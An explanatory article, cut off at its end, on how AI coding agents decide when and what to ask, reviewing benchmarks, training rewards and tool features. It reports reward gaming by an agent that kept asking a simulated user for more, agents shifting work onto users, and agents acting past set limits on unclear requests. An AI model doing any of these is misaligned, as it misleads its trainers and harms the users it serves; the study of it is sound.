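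The effort a person spends answering questions is hard to measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes counting each question and adding a penalty if it is hard to read or its answer is unlikely to be useful. Sometimes the agent should build something and let the person correct it, an option that *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes in its calculation. That probably works well for the colour of a button, which the person will see, but badly for a rounding rule that nobody looks at.

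The probability that the default is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. Stronger prompts seldom improved agents' judgement of when to ask in Ambig-SWE, so researchers have tried to train that judgement.

### Which missing details affect success

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which information helps an agent, then trained a model to ask for it. They started with 112 SWE-bench issues that expert annotators had marked as badly underspecified. They sorted the missing information into six kinds: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the problem, software versions and settings, and external references such as a link to documentation.

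GPT-5 then rewrote complete issues to remove some of these kinds of information. On 700 rewritten issues, a coding agent that could not ask questions succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% with the full issues.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided this loss among the six kinds using Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of issues with neither error information nor implementation details, 40% with error information alone, 30% with implementation details alone, and 44% with both. Error information adds 20 points when added first and 14 when added second, so its Shapley value is 17. Implementation details add 10 points when added first and 4 when added second, so their Shapley value is 7. The two values add up to the total gain of 24 points.

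In the real data, error information had the highest average value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). This makes sense for bug reports, because an error message often names the file where the program failed. But the margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The averages also don't show whether an effect was positive or negative.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. In their text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the underspecified issues and error information from 33%, while in their table the two figures are swapped. If the table is right, error information is both the detail most often left out and the most valuable one, and most of the mismatch they describe disappears.

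The ranking may also apply poorly to new features. The shop owner had no error to report, and her agent needed to know the expected behaviour instead.

### Which questions a person can answer

A question about something important is useless if the person can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened issues. They counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not.

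Answerable questions tended to be about something the person could see or copy, such as an error log or a version number. They also tended to be narrow, such as a request for a ten-line example rather than a description of the whole system. Unanswerable questions were often about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which hidden components run. These differences were statistically significant but small.

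This definition measures what somebody wrote down, which may differ from what they know. A person could often run a test and report the result even if the original issue didn't include it. People can also answer questions about choices they had never considered. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) studied a programming tool that asks its user about design decisions, and reports that some of the productive questions raised helpful ideas participants hadn't thought of. No earlier document would contain the answers, so a judge using Vijayvargiya and colleagues' definition would mark those questions as unanswerable. Training on that judgement could discourage the agent from asking about ambiguities the person hasn't noticed.

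### From measurements to a reward

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used four scores as rewards, each between 0 and 1, that take less computation than running the coding agent. They rejected the most direct reward, whether the agent fixed the issue after getting its answers, because every set of questions would need a full run of up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped.

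| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer |
| Diversity | Share of questions that aren't near-copies of others, including questions about other issues |
| Answerability | Share of questions that the full issue answers |
| Relevance | Average importance of the information requested, based on the Shapley values |

For example, take a set of four questions with no near-copies. One asks for something already in the issue, and the full issue contains new answers to two of the others, plus the redundant one. Non-redundancy is 0.75, diversity is 1 and answerability is 0.75. If two questions concern errors, with a weight of 1, and two concern expected behaviour, with a weight of 0.58, relevance is 0.79. The reward is the average of the four scores, about 0.82. (The paper prints two sets of weights, and these come from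 the one that roughly reproduces its reported relevance scores.)

The scores apply in order. If more than half the questions are redundant, the set gets zero on the later scores. Without this rule, the model could earn a high answerability score by asking for facts the person had already supplied.

The model, CLARITI, is a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It first learned to imitate 3,000 examples of shortened issues paired with suitable questions. It then wrote eight sets of questions for each of another 1,000 issues. A larger model scored the sets, and training made CLARITI more likely to produce those that scored above the average for that issue. The shortened issues came from projects that were not in the final test.

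### Fewer questions for the same success

In the test, a simulated user answered each model's questions about 250 shortened issues, and a separate coding agent then worked on those issues. The table includes versions of CLARITI trained without part of the process.

| Source of questions | Issues fixed | Average questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | n/a |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
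| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| None needed (full issue) | 41.6% | 0 | n/a |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three issues out of 250, which could easily be chance. The evidence that it asks fewer questions is stronger. If each question takes the person three minutes, CLARITI's questions take nine minutes per issue and raise the success rate by 14.4 percentage points. Asking them is then worthwhile if a failed attempt wastes more than about 63 minutes of the person's time (9 ÷ 0.144). For GPT-5's questions, the threshold is about 116 minutes.

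One issue described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few people reporting the bug would know. For another issue, CLARITI asked nothing, while the other models asked only redundant or unanswerable questions.

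Even so, the simulated user could answer only about one of the three questions CLARITI asked per issue. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the answerability score, the success rate fell to 24.4%, which they suggest is because unanswerable questions distract the coding agent. That explanation doesn't fit the other results in their table well. When GPT-5 asked the questions, about three per issue were ones the user couldn't answer, and the agent still did nearly as well as with CLARITI.

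### What imitation teaches

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) uses only imitation to train a model to ask clarifying questions. The researchers had Google's Gemini rewrite 10,000 programming problems to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and write clarifying questions for each altered problem. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a small model for writing code, on the resulting 29,896 examples, making it more likely to produce the example questions when given the altered problems.

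One test problem breaks off in the middle of a sentence, asking for a function that returns True if a list has two distinct elements "that". The original DeepSeek Coder wrote a function that looks for repeated numbers. ClarifyCoder pointed out that the description was incomplete and asked for the rest.

After training, the share of responses to unclear test problems that asked a question rose from 24% to 57%, and the share that asked a good question rose from 21% to 48%. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt helped much less. Incomplete problems were the easiest to notice. One version of ClarifyCoder asked questions about 76% of them, compared with 49% of contradictory problems.

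However, ClarifyCoder wrote correct programs less often than the model it came from. After asking any questions and getting answers, the original model solved 42% of the unclear problems and ClarifyCoder solved 35%. A version that asked even more questions solved 29%. Wu and colleagues assumed that every question received a correct answer, so bad answers are unlikely to explain the drop.

This may be partly because the training examples end with the question, so ClarifyCoder learned when to ask but wasn't trained to write a program from the answer. The original model may also have memorized some solutions, because the test altered a well-known set of problems. Another model, CodeQwen1.5, never asked a question and still solved 48%, which Wu and colleagues take as a possible sign that the problems were in its training data. Fine-tuning didn't reduce ClarifyCoder's general programming ability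 much. It solved 73% of the original, clear problems, about as many as before.

CLARITI also gained little from imitation, with a success rate only 1.8 points higher than asking nothing. Examples can teach a model what a sensible question looks like and which kinds of request usually need one. But the model learns to reproduce each example whether or not the question would have helped, and it learns nothing about the other questions it could have asked.

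### What a reward adds

A reward lets the model try several questions and learn which of its own attempts worked better. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes scoring each question by how much it helps a fixed model predict the correct final answer:

```
reward = log(probability with the exchange / probability without it)
```

If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the reward is log(4), or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. If it doesn't change, the reward is zero. This reward is harder to apply to code, because many different programs can meet the same requirement.

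In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 120 coding tasks. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model was tested on 30 tasks it had not seen. Its questions were more precise than before, and it found more of the gaps and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of common gaps, though 30 tasks is a small test.

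Rewarding agents for asking questions doesn't always help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents that use tools for tasks such as bookings and that received a bonus in training for asking the user to repeat or repair missing information. The bonus did not improve their success. The training compares groups of attempts at the same task, and the bonus changed the comparison in only 2% to 7% of groups. The agents mostly did not understand which requirement was still open.

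### How a reward can go wrong

A simulated user can make poor questions look effective. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. The cooperative simulated user responded with the next part of its hidden goal, so the agent earned a high reward without working out what it needed to know. A real shop owner would probably have answered "no", since she believed her request was complete. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

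Another danger is that the agent asks the person for facts it could look up. CLARITI's redundancy score checks only the text of the issue, not the codebase. If the full issue named the file containing a setting, CLARITI could earn credit for asking where the setting was, even if a quick search would have found it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

CLARITI also asks all its questions before the coding agent starts work, so it can't ask about gaps that appear only in the code. When Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from inspecting the database in their query tasks, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. They had chosen gaps that people would discover during the work, so the drop might be smaller on ordinary tasks.

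Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tried to stop the agent from passing its work to the user. Their reward subtracted 0.5 points for a question that would require work such as inspecting code, and 0.1 for one that the simulated user considered but couldn't answer. Without these penalties, the agent asked more and more of these burdensome questions. A developer looking only at task success would have missed most of the difference, because this agent scored 53 at finding the functions that needed changing and the fully trained agent scored 56. But only 38% of its sessions needed little effort from the user, compared with 76% for the fully trained agent.

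The penalty relied on a simulated user's estimate of effort. In a trial with 33 programmers, the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the untrained one, although such questions had been rare in simulation.

An agent could also pass too many decisions to the person. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents that met faults they could not fix. The agents usually gathered enough evidence to recognise the problem within about eight steps, then made an average of 39 more tool calls. Giving them a way to ask a human for help reduced this waste, but encouraging them to use it risked early handovers of faults they could have fixed. If training rewards every handover, an agent may learn to ask for approval of each small choice, leaving the person to make most of the technical decisions.

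None of these coding rewards fully accounts for how much work a wrong guess would cause. In Trinh and colleagues' scores for individual questions, a question gains 0.3 if it hits a real gap and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, so asking raises the expected score when the chance of hitting a gap is above 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold, but it doesn't depend on whether a mistake would take 30 minutes or four hours to repair. A better reward would subtract for the person's time and add for the rework avoided. Somebody would have to estimate that rework for each training task, which is much harder than checking whether the agent found a missing detail.

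## SWE-Clar and drawing out a client's requirements for new software

An agent that repairs an existing program can answer many of its questions by reading the code, but an agent that builds something new has much less information. If a hair salon asks for a booking site, no file records whether customers may cancel on the day of the appointment or what happens when two people choose the same slot. A wrong guess also tends to cause more problems, because the agent builds later parts of the program on top of it.

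The client may not have made these decisions either. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which tone when asked. The person works it out only after seeing one draft that is too personal and another that is too distant. Kim and colleagues trained models to offer options while a person's wishes were vague and to narrow the options as the wishes became firmer. In a trial with 75 people, users of these models were more satisfied and finished sooner. The trial involved writing rather than software, but a client who can't picture a screen until they see one is in much the same position.

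Even when the client knows what they want, models discover little of it. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 new websites. The opening requests left out 632 requirements in total, and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, drew out 32% of them. No model drew out more than about 1% of the requirements for visual style. Of the ten types of site, models did worst on online shops, where they drew out an average of 5% of the requirements. Most of the models stopped within eight questions, but GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 and still drew out only 13%, so stopping too soon can't fully explain the low results.

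### From a request to two grades

In *SWE-Clar*, the agent interviews a client and then builds the software. The 100 tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and each job paid at least $4,000. The researchers chose jobs that an agent could do on a local machine and that tests could grade, which excluded design work that is hard to judge objectively. GPT-6 Astra read each client's original request and conversation with the freelancer and picked out the most important requirements, three to seven per task and 512 in total. Two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the tasks.

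The paper illustrates the process with a fictional commission that involves refunds for cancellations. Suppose the request says the program should handle cancellations but omits the refund rule. The agent receives the request and a workspace of files and data, which it can inspect but not yet change. It asks the client which cancellations qualify for a refund.

GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client. It has the complete requirements and is instructed to answer the agent's question without volunteering unrelated requirements. If the agent asks for the entire specification, the client must make it choose a topic first. In this case, the client drafts a reply saying that only approved cancellations get a refund.

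Another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the supervisor, checks the client's draft reply before the agent sees it and returns it if the draft is wrong, omits something the agent asked for, or reveals too much. Across 4,418 questions, the supervisor asked for revisions to 561 replies. Just over half of those drafts were wrong, and about a tenth of the revised replies were still wrong. The researchers give no error rate for the 3,857 replies that passed the first time. The supervisor may share the client's misreadings because both are the same model.

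The agent also has to ask how users will start the program and what its output should look like, because the tests depend on both. It can ask as many questions as it wants and decides when to stop. Two separate runs then start from the same conversation.

In one run, the agent builds the program with no further help from the client. Tests submit an approved cancellation and an unapproved one, and check that only the approved one leads to a refund. The agent passes a task only if its program passes every test, so a program that refunds both fails even if it does everything else correctly. In the other run, the agent answers questions about what the program should do, and GPT-5.6 Luna marks each answer as correct, partial or incorrect. The runs have to be separate because asking which cancellations qualify for a refund would reveal to the agent that some don't.

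### How much the questions helped

The researchers ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions. The table shows the share of tasks that passed.

| Model | No questions | Agent's own questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between Luna's score with no questions and its score with full requirements, and 52% of the gap for Flash. But the very low scores without questions probably exaggerate how badly the agents misunderstood what the client wanted. A program with the right refund rule will fail if it names an output field differently from the tests, and an agent could hardly guess every name. A real client could point out a wrong name in a minute. Without asking anything, Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements.

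Both models did much worse in a version that let them ask questions while they coded. Luna's score fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as new answers arrived. The agents may also have asked about fewer requirements once they could start coding, since they explained the requirements less accurately at the end.

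### Where requirements get lost

A task can fail because the agent never learned a requirement, because it learned the requirement but didn't build it, or because of a programming error that no question could have prevented. Comparing the agent's answers with its code helps separate these causes.

In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should produce empty results. But its program broke this rule because it first converted any input into a list. This turned an empty dictionary, the wrong type of data, into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results instead of an error and failed the test.

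The last two columns below show failed requirements as a share of all 512.

| Model | Tasks passed | Clarification score | Explained correctly, but failed | Not fully explained, and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
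| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 7.8% | 15.4% |

All nine models failed to build between 6% and 8% of the requirements that they could explain correctly. The stronger models did better mainly because they had fewer failures on requirements they couldn't fully explain.

The runs with full requirements allow an estimate of all three losses for Luna and Flash. Luna failed 6.8% of requirements even when it had all of them from the start, so ordinary faults probably cause about that many failures in any condition. After asking its own questions, it failed about 12% of the requirements it could explain correctly. The excess over 6.8% is the loss between knowing a requirement and building it. This loss amounts to 2.7% of all requirements, because Luna could correctly explain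 only about half of them. Its remaining failures come from requirements it didn't fully know.

| Cause of failure, as a share of all requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not fully know the requirement | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| Agent knew it but did not build it | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary fault | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| Total | 18.2% | 23.2% |

Missing knowledge is the largest loss for both models, at about half of the total. Most of it concerns things the client never fully explained because the agent didn't ask or asked too narrowly. Of Luna's 258 partial or incorrect answers, only about 36 were about requirements the client had fully disclosed. Across the nine models, agents typically ended the conversation with full information on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

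This split assumes that ordinary faults are equally common in all requirements. Simple requirements are easier to build, so if agents also understand those best, the true loss between knowing a requirement and building it is larger than 2.7%.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, could correctly explain about two-thirds of the requirements it failed, so missing knowledge accounts for at most about a third of its failures. The researchers didn't run Astra with full requirements, so it's unclear how many of its other failures were ordinary faults and how many were requirements it knew but didn't carry into the code.

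### Turning answers into code

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that getting more information out of a client doesn't guarantee a better program. They had agents rebuild 480 open-source projects from short, vague requests and let them ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. GPT-5.5 obtained more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (74% vs. 70%) but passed slightly fewer tests (37% vs. 38%).

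SWE-Clar varied how many questions GLM-5.1 could ask on 50 of the smaller projects. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 increased the share of tests it passed from 23% to 37%. With a limit of 24, GLM-5.1 drew out still more requirements but passed only 34% of the tests, and more of its questions were ones the simulated user had no answer to.

The form of the information also matters. Peng and colleagues gave six models the vague request along with every answer that the simulated user could have provided. Four still did worse than with the original, well-organised description. In a conversation, the requirements are scattered over many replies, and the agent has to combine and remember them while it builds. This may partly explain why agents in SWE-Clar fail to build some of the requirements they have learned.

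The largest improvement came from giving GLM-5.1 example tests as files it could run. It then passed 62% of all tests instead of 37%, although it obtained slightly fewer requirements through questions. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent being able to run the examples and fix whatever failed. An agent without the files could get the same examples by asking, but it may not have asked for all of them, so some of the gain could come from extra information.

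An agent could apply this by immediately turning each answer, such as the shop owner's price for a $200 order, into a test. The test will keep failing until the code is right, whereas the agent can easily lose track of an answer given early in a long conversation.

### A client who has already decided

SWE-Clar's simulated client can answer any relevant question on the first day, but the real clients took longer to state their requirements. Among the requirements that came up after the original request, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. When a client changed their mind, the researchers used the final version of the requirement in their analysis of these conversations. If the tasks do the same, the simulated client may immediately give an answer that the real client took weeks to settle on.

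A client with fixed requirements also learns nothing from seeing a draft, and such learning is one of the main reasons to keep talking during the work. The poor results for questions during coding therefore don't show that a real project should ask all its questions before coding starts. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) instead has the simulated user reveal requirements over several turns as the agent works.

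The choice of simulated client could also change the scores in SWE-Clar, where only seven points separate the top three models. When Peng and colleagues changed only the model playing the user, GLM-5.1's score ranged from 27% to 41%, and it scored lowest with the user that disclosed the most requirements. In customer-service tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found differences of up to nine percentage points, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users pushed back less often than people did when a conversation went wrong.

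The agents also had instructions to look for unclear decisions and to check the expected inputs and outputs with the client. Agents in Ambig-SWE often asked nothing about a vague request, so an agent without such instructions might score closer to the 6% that Luna scored without asking questions.

Tests determine the pass rates, so these don't depend on a model's judgement. The researchers confirmed that the tests accepted a correct alternative program for every task and rejected one with a deliberate mistake. The split between the three losses is less certain because it relies on Luna's marking of the answers, and an agent's answer may leave out requirements that its code meets. Luna's code passed the tests for 81% of the requirements on which its answer was only partial. In one case, its answer omitted what should happen when a search finds nothing, but its program handled that correctly.

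GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because it chose the requirements and helped write the tests. An agent is likely to ask about the requirements that the same model would select. Its lead is also uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals are 58% to 76% for its score and 53% to 72% for Claude Opus 5's. The benefit of asking questions is much clearer, with an interval of 33 to 53 percentage points for Luna, but the researchers measured it only for the two cheapest models.

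Astra's calls cost an average of $5.39 per task. That isn't directly comparable to the original jobs, which paid freelancers at least $4,000 each, because the tasks are reduced versions of them. The agents worked with made-up records, local stand-ins for outside services and, in some cases, a starter program that already ran. The freelancers had to work with the client's real accounts and live systems, and the client could still change their mind.

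## Clarifying questions in the coding tools people use

The agents in SWE-Clar asked questions because the researchers told them to. In everyday use, whether an agent asks depends partly on the coding tool it runs in. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all give the agent a dedicated way to ask the user questions, and a planning mode in which it works out a design before changing any code.

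### How the tools ask

Claude Code asks multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can ask one to four at a time, each with two to four options, and can let the person choose more than one option. Developers who build their own applications on Claude Code can add a box where the person can type a different answer, and have Claude attach small mock-ups when the choice is about layout or colour. In Builder Methods' *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code*, a lesson for developers, the options also come with recommendations and short explanations.

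Work normally stops until the person answers. Subagents, which Claude starts to handle parts of a larger job, cannot use the question tool, so when a requirement is unclear they have to guess or report the problem to the main agent.

Claude asks clarifying questions most often in plan mode, after reading the codebase and before proposing a plan. These questions are about what the person wants, while permission requests are about what the agent may do, such as delete a file. OpenAI's glossary for Codex likewise uses "approval request" only for restricted actions.

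OpenAI's Codex gained its question tool in early 2026. Rao, in *Feat: request user input tool*, limited it to three questions at a time and advised the agent to "prefer 1 unless multiple independent decisions block progress". Cunningham, in *Improve Default mode prompt (less confusion with Plan mode)*, then clarified that the tool worked only in plan mode, so people who skipped planning got an agent without it. Codex's planning instructions from the same period, *plan prompt*, told the agent to keep asking until the specification was "decision complete", with the approach, interfaces, edge cases, tests and much else settled before any coding. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) describes a September test version that replaced an earlier tool for sending simpler messages with a new way to send structured questions in the middle of a task.

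Gemini CLI's agent can ask multiple-choice, free-text and yes/no questions, according to *Ask User Tool*, a page of its documentation. In plan mode, it can write only to files in Markdown, a plain-text format for documents, so it can draft a plan but can't change the program. The software enforces this restriction, which makes it more dependable than telling the model to wait. But once the person approves the plan, the agent can edit the program, and the restriction doesn't ensure that the code follows the plan.

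Some teams go further and write a full specification first. GitHub released Spec Kit, a free set of tools for this, in September 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) describes its stages: the team states what it wants in ordinary language, checks the statements for consistency, divides the work into tasks, and only then has the agent write the code.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

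Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it, using 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It counts both by turn, a stretch of work that lasts until Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the person interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read the sessions, so they had Claude rate how complex each goal was and sort the reasons for stopping.

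On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic, which gives the values from Anthropic's chart. Claude asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones. Interruptions also increased with complexity, but more slowly.

Many of Claude's stops had little to do with design intent, however. The table gives the most common reasons across all levels of difficulty.

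| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
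| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 48% of Claude's stops, those to offer a choice of approach or clarify a vague request, were clearly about what the person wanted. If the mix was the same on the most complex goals, Claude asked such questions in about 8% of turns (16.4% × 48%). People interrupted to correct Claude, add context or change the requirements in about 2.6% of turns (7.1% × 37%). Even on this narrower count, Claude raised these matters more often than people did.

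Claude asked more often on harder tasks, but that doesn't mean it asked at the right times. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that some of the questions may be needless and that features such as plan mode may affect the rate. If people turn on plan mode for their hardest tasks, Claude will ask more on those tasks however good its judgement is. The study also didn't count the ambiguities that Claude didn't ask about, so we can't tell whether asking in 16% of turns was often enough. That rate would be too low if, for example, half of all turns contained a real ambiguity.

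There is some evidence that agents often act on unclear requests without asking about them. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a study that gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 2,208 underspecified requests for managing servers and similar systems. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs broke at least one limit the researchers had set. Warnings about possible consequences did little to stop the agents from going ahead when it was unclear what they should act on. The requests were deliberately unclear, so the rate on ordinary work should be lower.

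People don't interrupt much either. New users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching for problems. That seems plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

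### Whether people's answers improve the result

The best test would randomly give some developers a tool that asks questions or submits a plan, give others the same tool without those features, and compare the software they produce. None of the three makers appears to have published such a test. The large gains in SWE-Clar were measured with a simulated client, and the evidence from real users is indirect.

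Anthropic's report on expertise in agentic coding covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Assodigitale's *Anthropic: con più esperienza del settore l'agentic coding ha più successo* (2026), requests succeeded 65% of the time when the person was an expert in the subject the software was for, and 39% when they were a novice. Programming experience seems to have mattered less, since people who worked in software succeeded 60% of the time and people in law 57%. This fits the idea that agents often fail because they lack information that only the person has. But experts probably also asked for different things, and the study doesn't separate what they put in their requests from their answers to questions.

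Another Anthropic study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), gives a reason to be careful about the answers themselves. In it, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis of whether a fictional advice programme for farms was working. The analysis involved four choices, each between two reasonable methods. Without telling the analysts, the researchers randomly assigned each agent an option to favour in each choice. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data.

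The analysts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Without its influence, they should have taken it about half the time, so the agent apparently changed about 72% of the choices that would have gone the other way (36 ÷ 50). Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* adds that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments to explain a choice, and only 15% said where the arguments came from.

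Claude Code's questions can also come with a recommendation, so an answer recorded as the person's intent may be the agent's own default, which the person accepted because it sounded reasonable. This matters a great deal for a refund policy, but little for a technical choice such as which code library to use, where the agent may well know more. A short "recommended" label probably sways people less than an agent that argues its case, and the trial involved only one task. Even so, toolmakers could sensibly leave recommendations off questions about what the person wants.

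### One request from question to review

Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks an agent to let customers cancel appointments online. The agent starts in plan mode by reading the code of her booking site. It learns that customers pay a $20 deposit by card, which she hadn't mentioned, and that the site already has a function for refunds. It doesn't have to ask her about either. But no file records how late a customer may cancel, what happens to the deposit, or whether the free slot should open to other customers at once. The agent asks her these three things, each with a few options, and records her answers with two examples:

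Customers can cancel until 24 hours before the appointment. They get the full $20 deposit back, and the slot opens to other customers at once.

Appointment on Tuesday at 15:00:
  cancel Monday 14:00 -> accepted, $20 refunded, slot open
  cancel Monday 16:00 -> refused, no refund, slot still taken
```

The owner reads and approves this. The agent turns the examples into tests, writes the code and gets the tests to pass. The tests use a stand-in for the card company that confirms a refund happened but doesn't check the amount. The site's old refund function keeps 60 cents for the card fee, so customers would get back $19.40.

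A separate AI reviewer then receives the code changes, the specification and the owner's original answers. It follows the refund into the old function, sees the deduction and reports that it breaks rule 2. Without the specification, the reviewer would have had little reason to object, since reusing an existing function is normally good practice. OpenAI's test of written rules for Codex suggests that written rules like these can help a lot.

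The table shows some errors that could arise along the way.

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooks the deposits | Reading the code |
| The agent assumes that the salon keeps every deposit | The questions |
| The agent records the limit as 24 hours after booking | The owner reading the specification, or a reviewer who has her answers |
| The code counts calendar days and accepts a cancellation 23 hours ahead | The tests |
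| The refund is 60 cents short | AI review against the specification |
| The owner forgets that colour appointments need 48 hours' notice | Nothing |

The owner was thinking of haircuts when she chose 24 hours. A colour appointment takes most of a stylist's afternoon, and the salon has always asked for two days' notice to cancel one. Her answer is wrong, but the specification, tests and code all match it, so the reviewer correctly finds no fault. She will probably learn of the mistake when somebody cancels a colour appointment the day before. The agent could have noticed that the site lists different kinds of appointment and asked whether the same limit applied to all of them.

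The reviewer needs the owner's original answers because the agent wrote the specification, the tests and the code from a single reading of them. If the agent misread an answer, all three would contain the same mistake, and a reviewer who had only the specification would approve it. The reviewer also has to look for faults that no rule mentions. For example, a customer might be able to cancel a stranger's appointment by changing a number in the web address, which none of the owner's three rules forbids.

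### The attention that questions use

The main objection to clarifying questions and plans is that they take up human attention that is already too scarce for code review. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour that people worked. Interactive Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for somebody to respond. One engineer compared the job to minding small children, who make as much fuss over small problems as over serious ones.

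Fortin is writing for a company that sells AI software, and the company's blog post offers ways to give agents less attention. The 80% may also include time when Claude had finished and was waiting for its next instruction. But the juice box describes the problem well. If an agent asks about a variable name and a refund policy in the same tone, the person has to read both questions to learn which matters.

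A good question can still save much more attention than it uses. If the cancellation feature were 600 lines long, careful reading at 400 lines an hour would take 90 minutes, and the owner can't read code anyway. Answering three questions and checking a few lines of specification might take her five minutes. This replaces only the part of the reading that would check whether the code does what she intended, so somebody or something else still has to look for bugs. And if the agent would have guessed all three answers correctly, the questions only reassure her.

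Timing also affects how much of a person's time the questions take. Suppose each answer takes three minutes, and the person needs another ten to get back to what they were doing. Three questions asked separately then take 39 minutes, while three asked together take 19. This is a good argument for a planning stage that gathers the questions at the start. Such a stage also fits the evidence from Gulati and colleagues that learning the goal even a little late is nearly useless to the agent. The drawback is that some questions only occur to the agent or the person once part of the software exists.

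### Approving without reading

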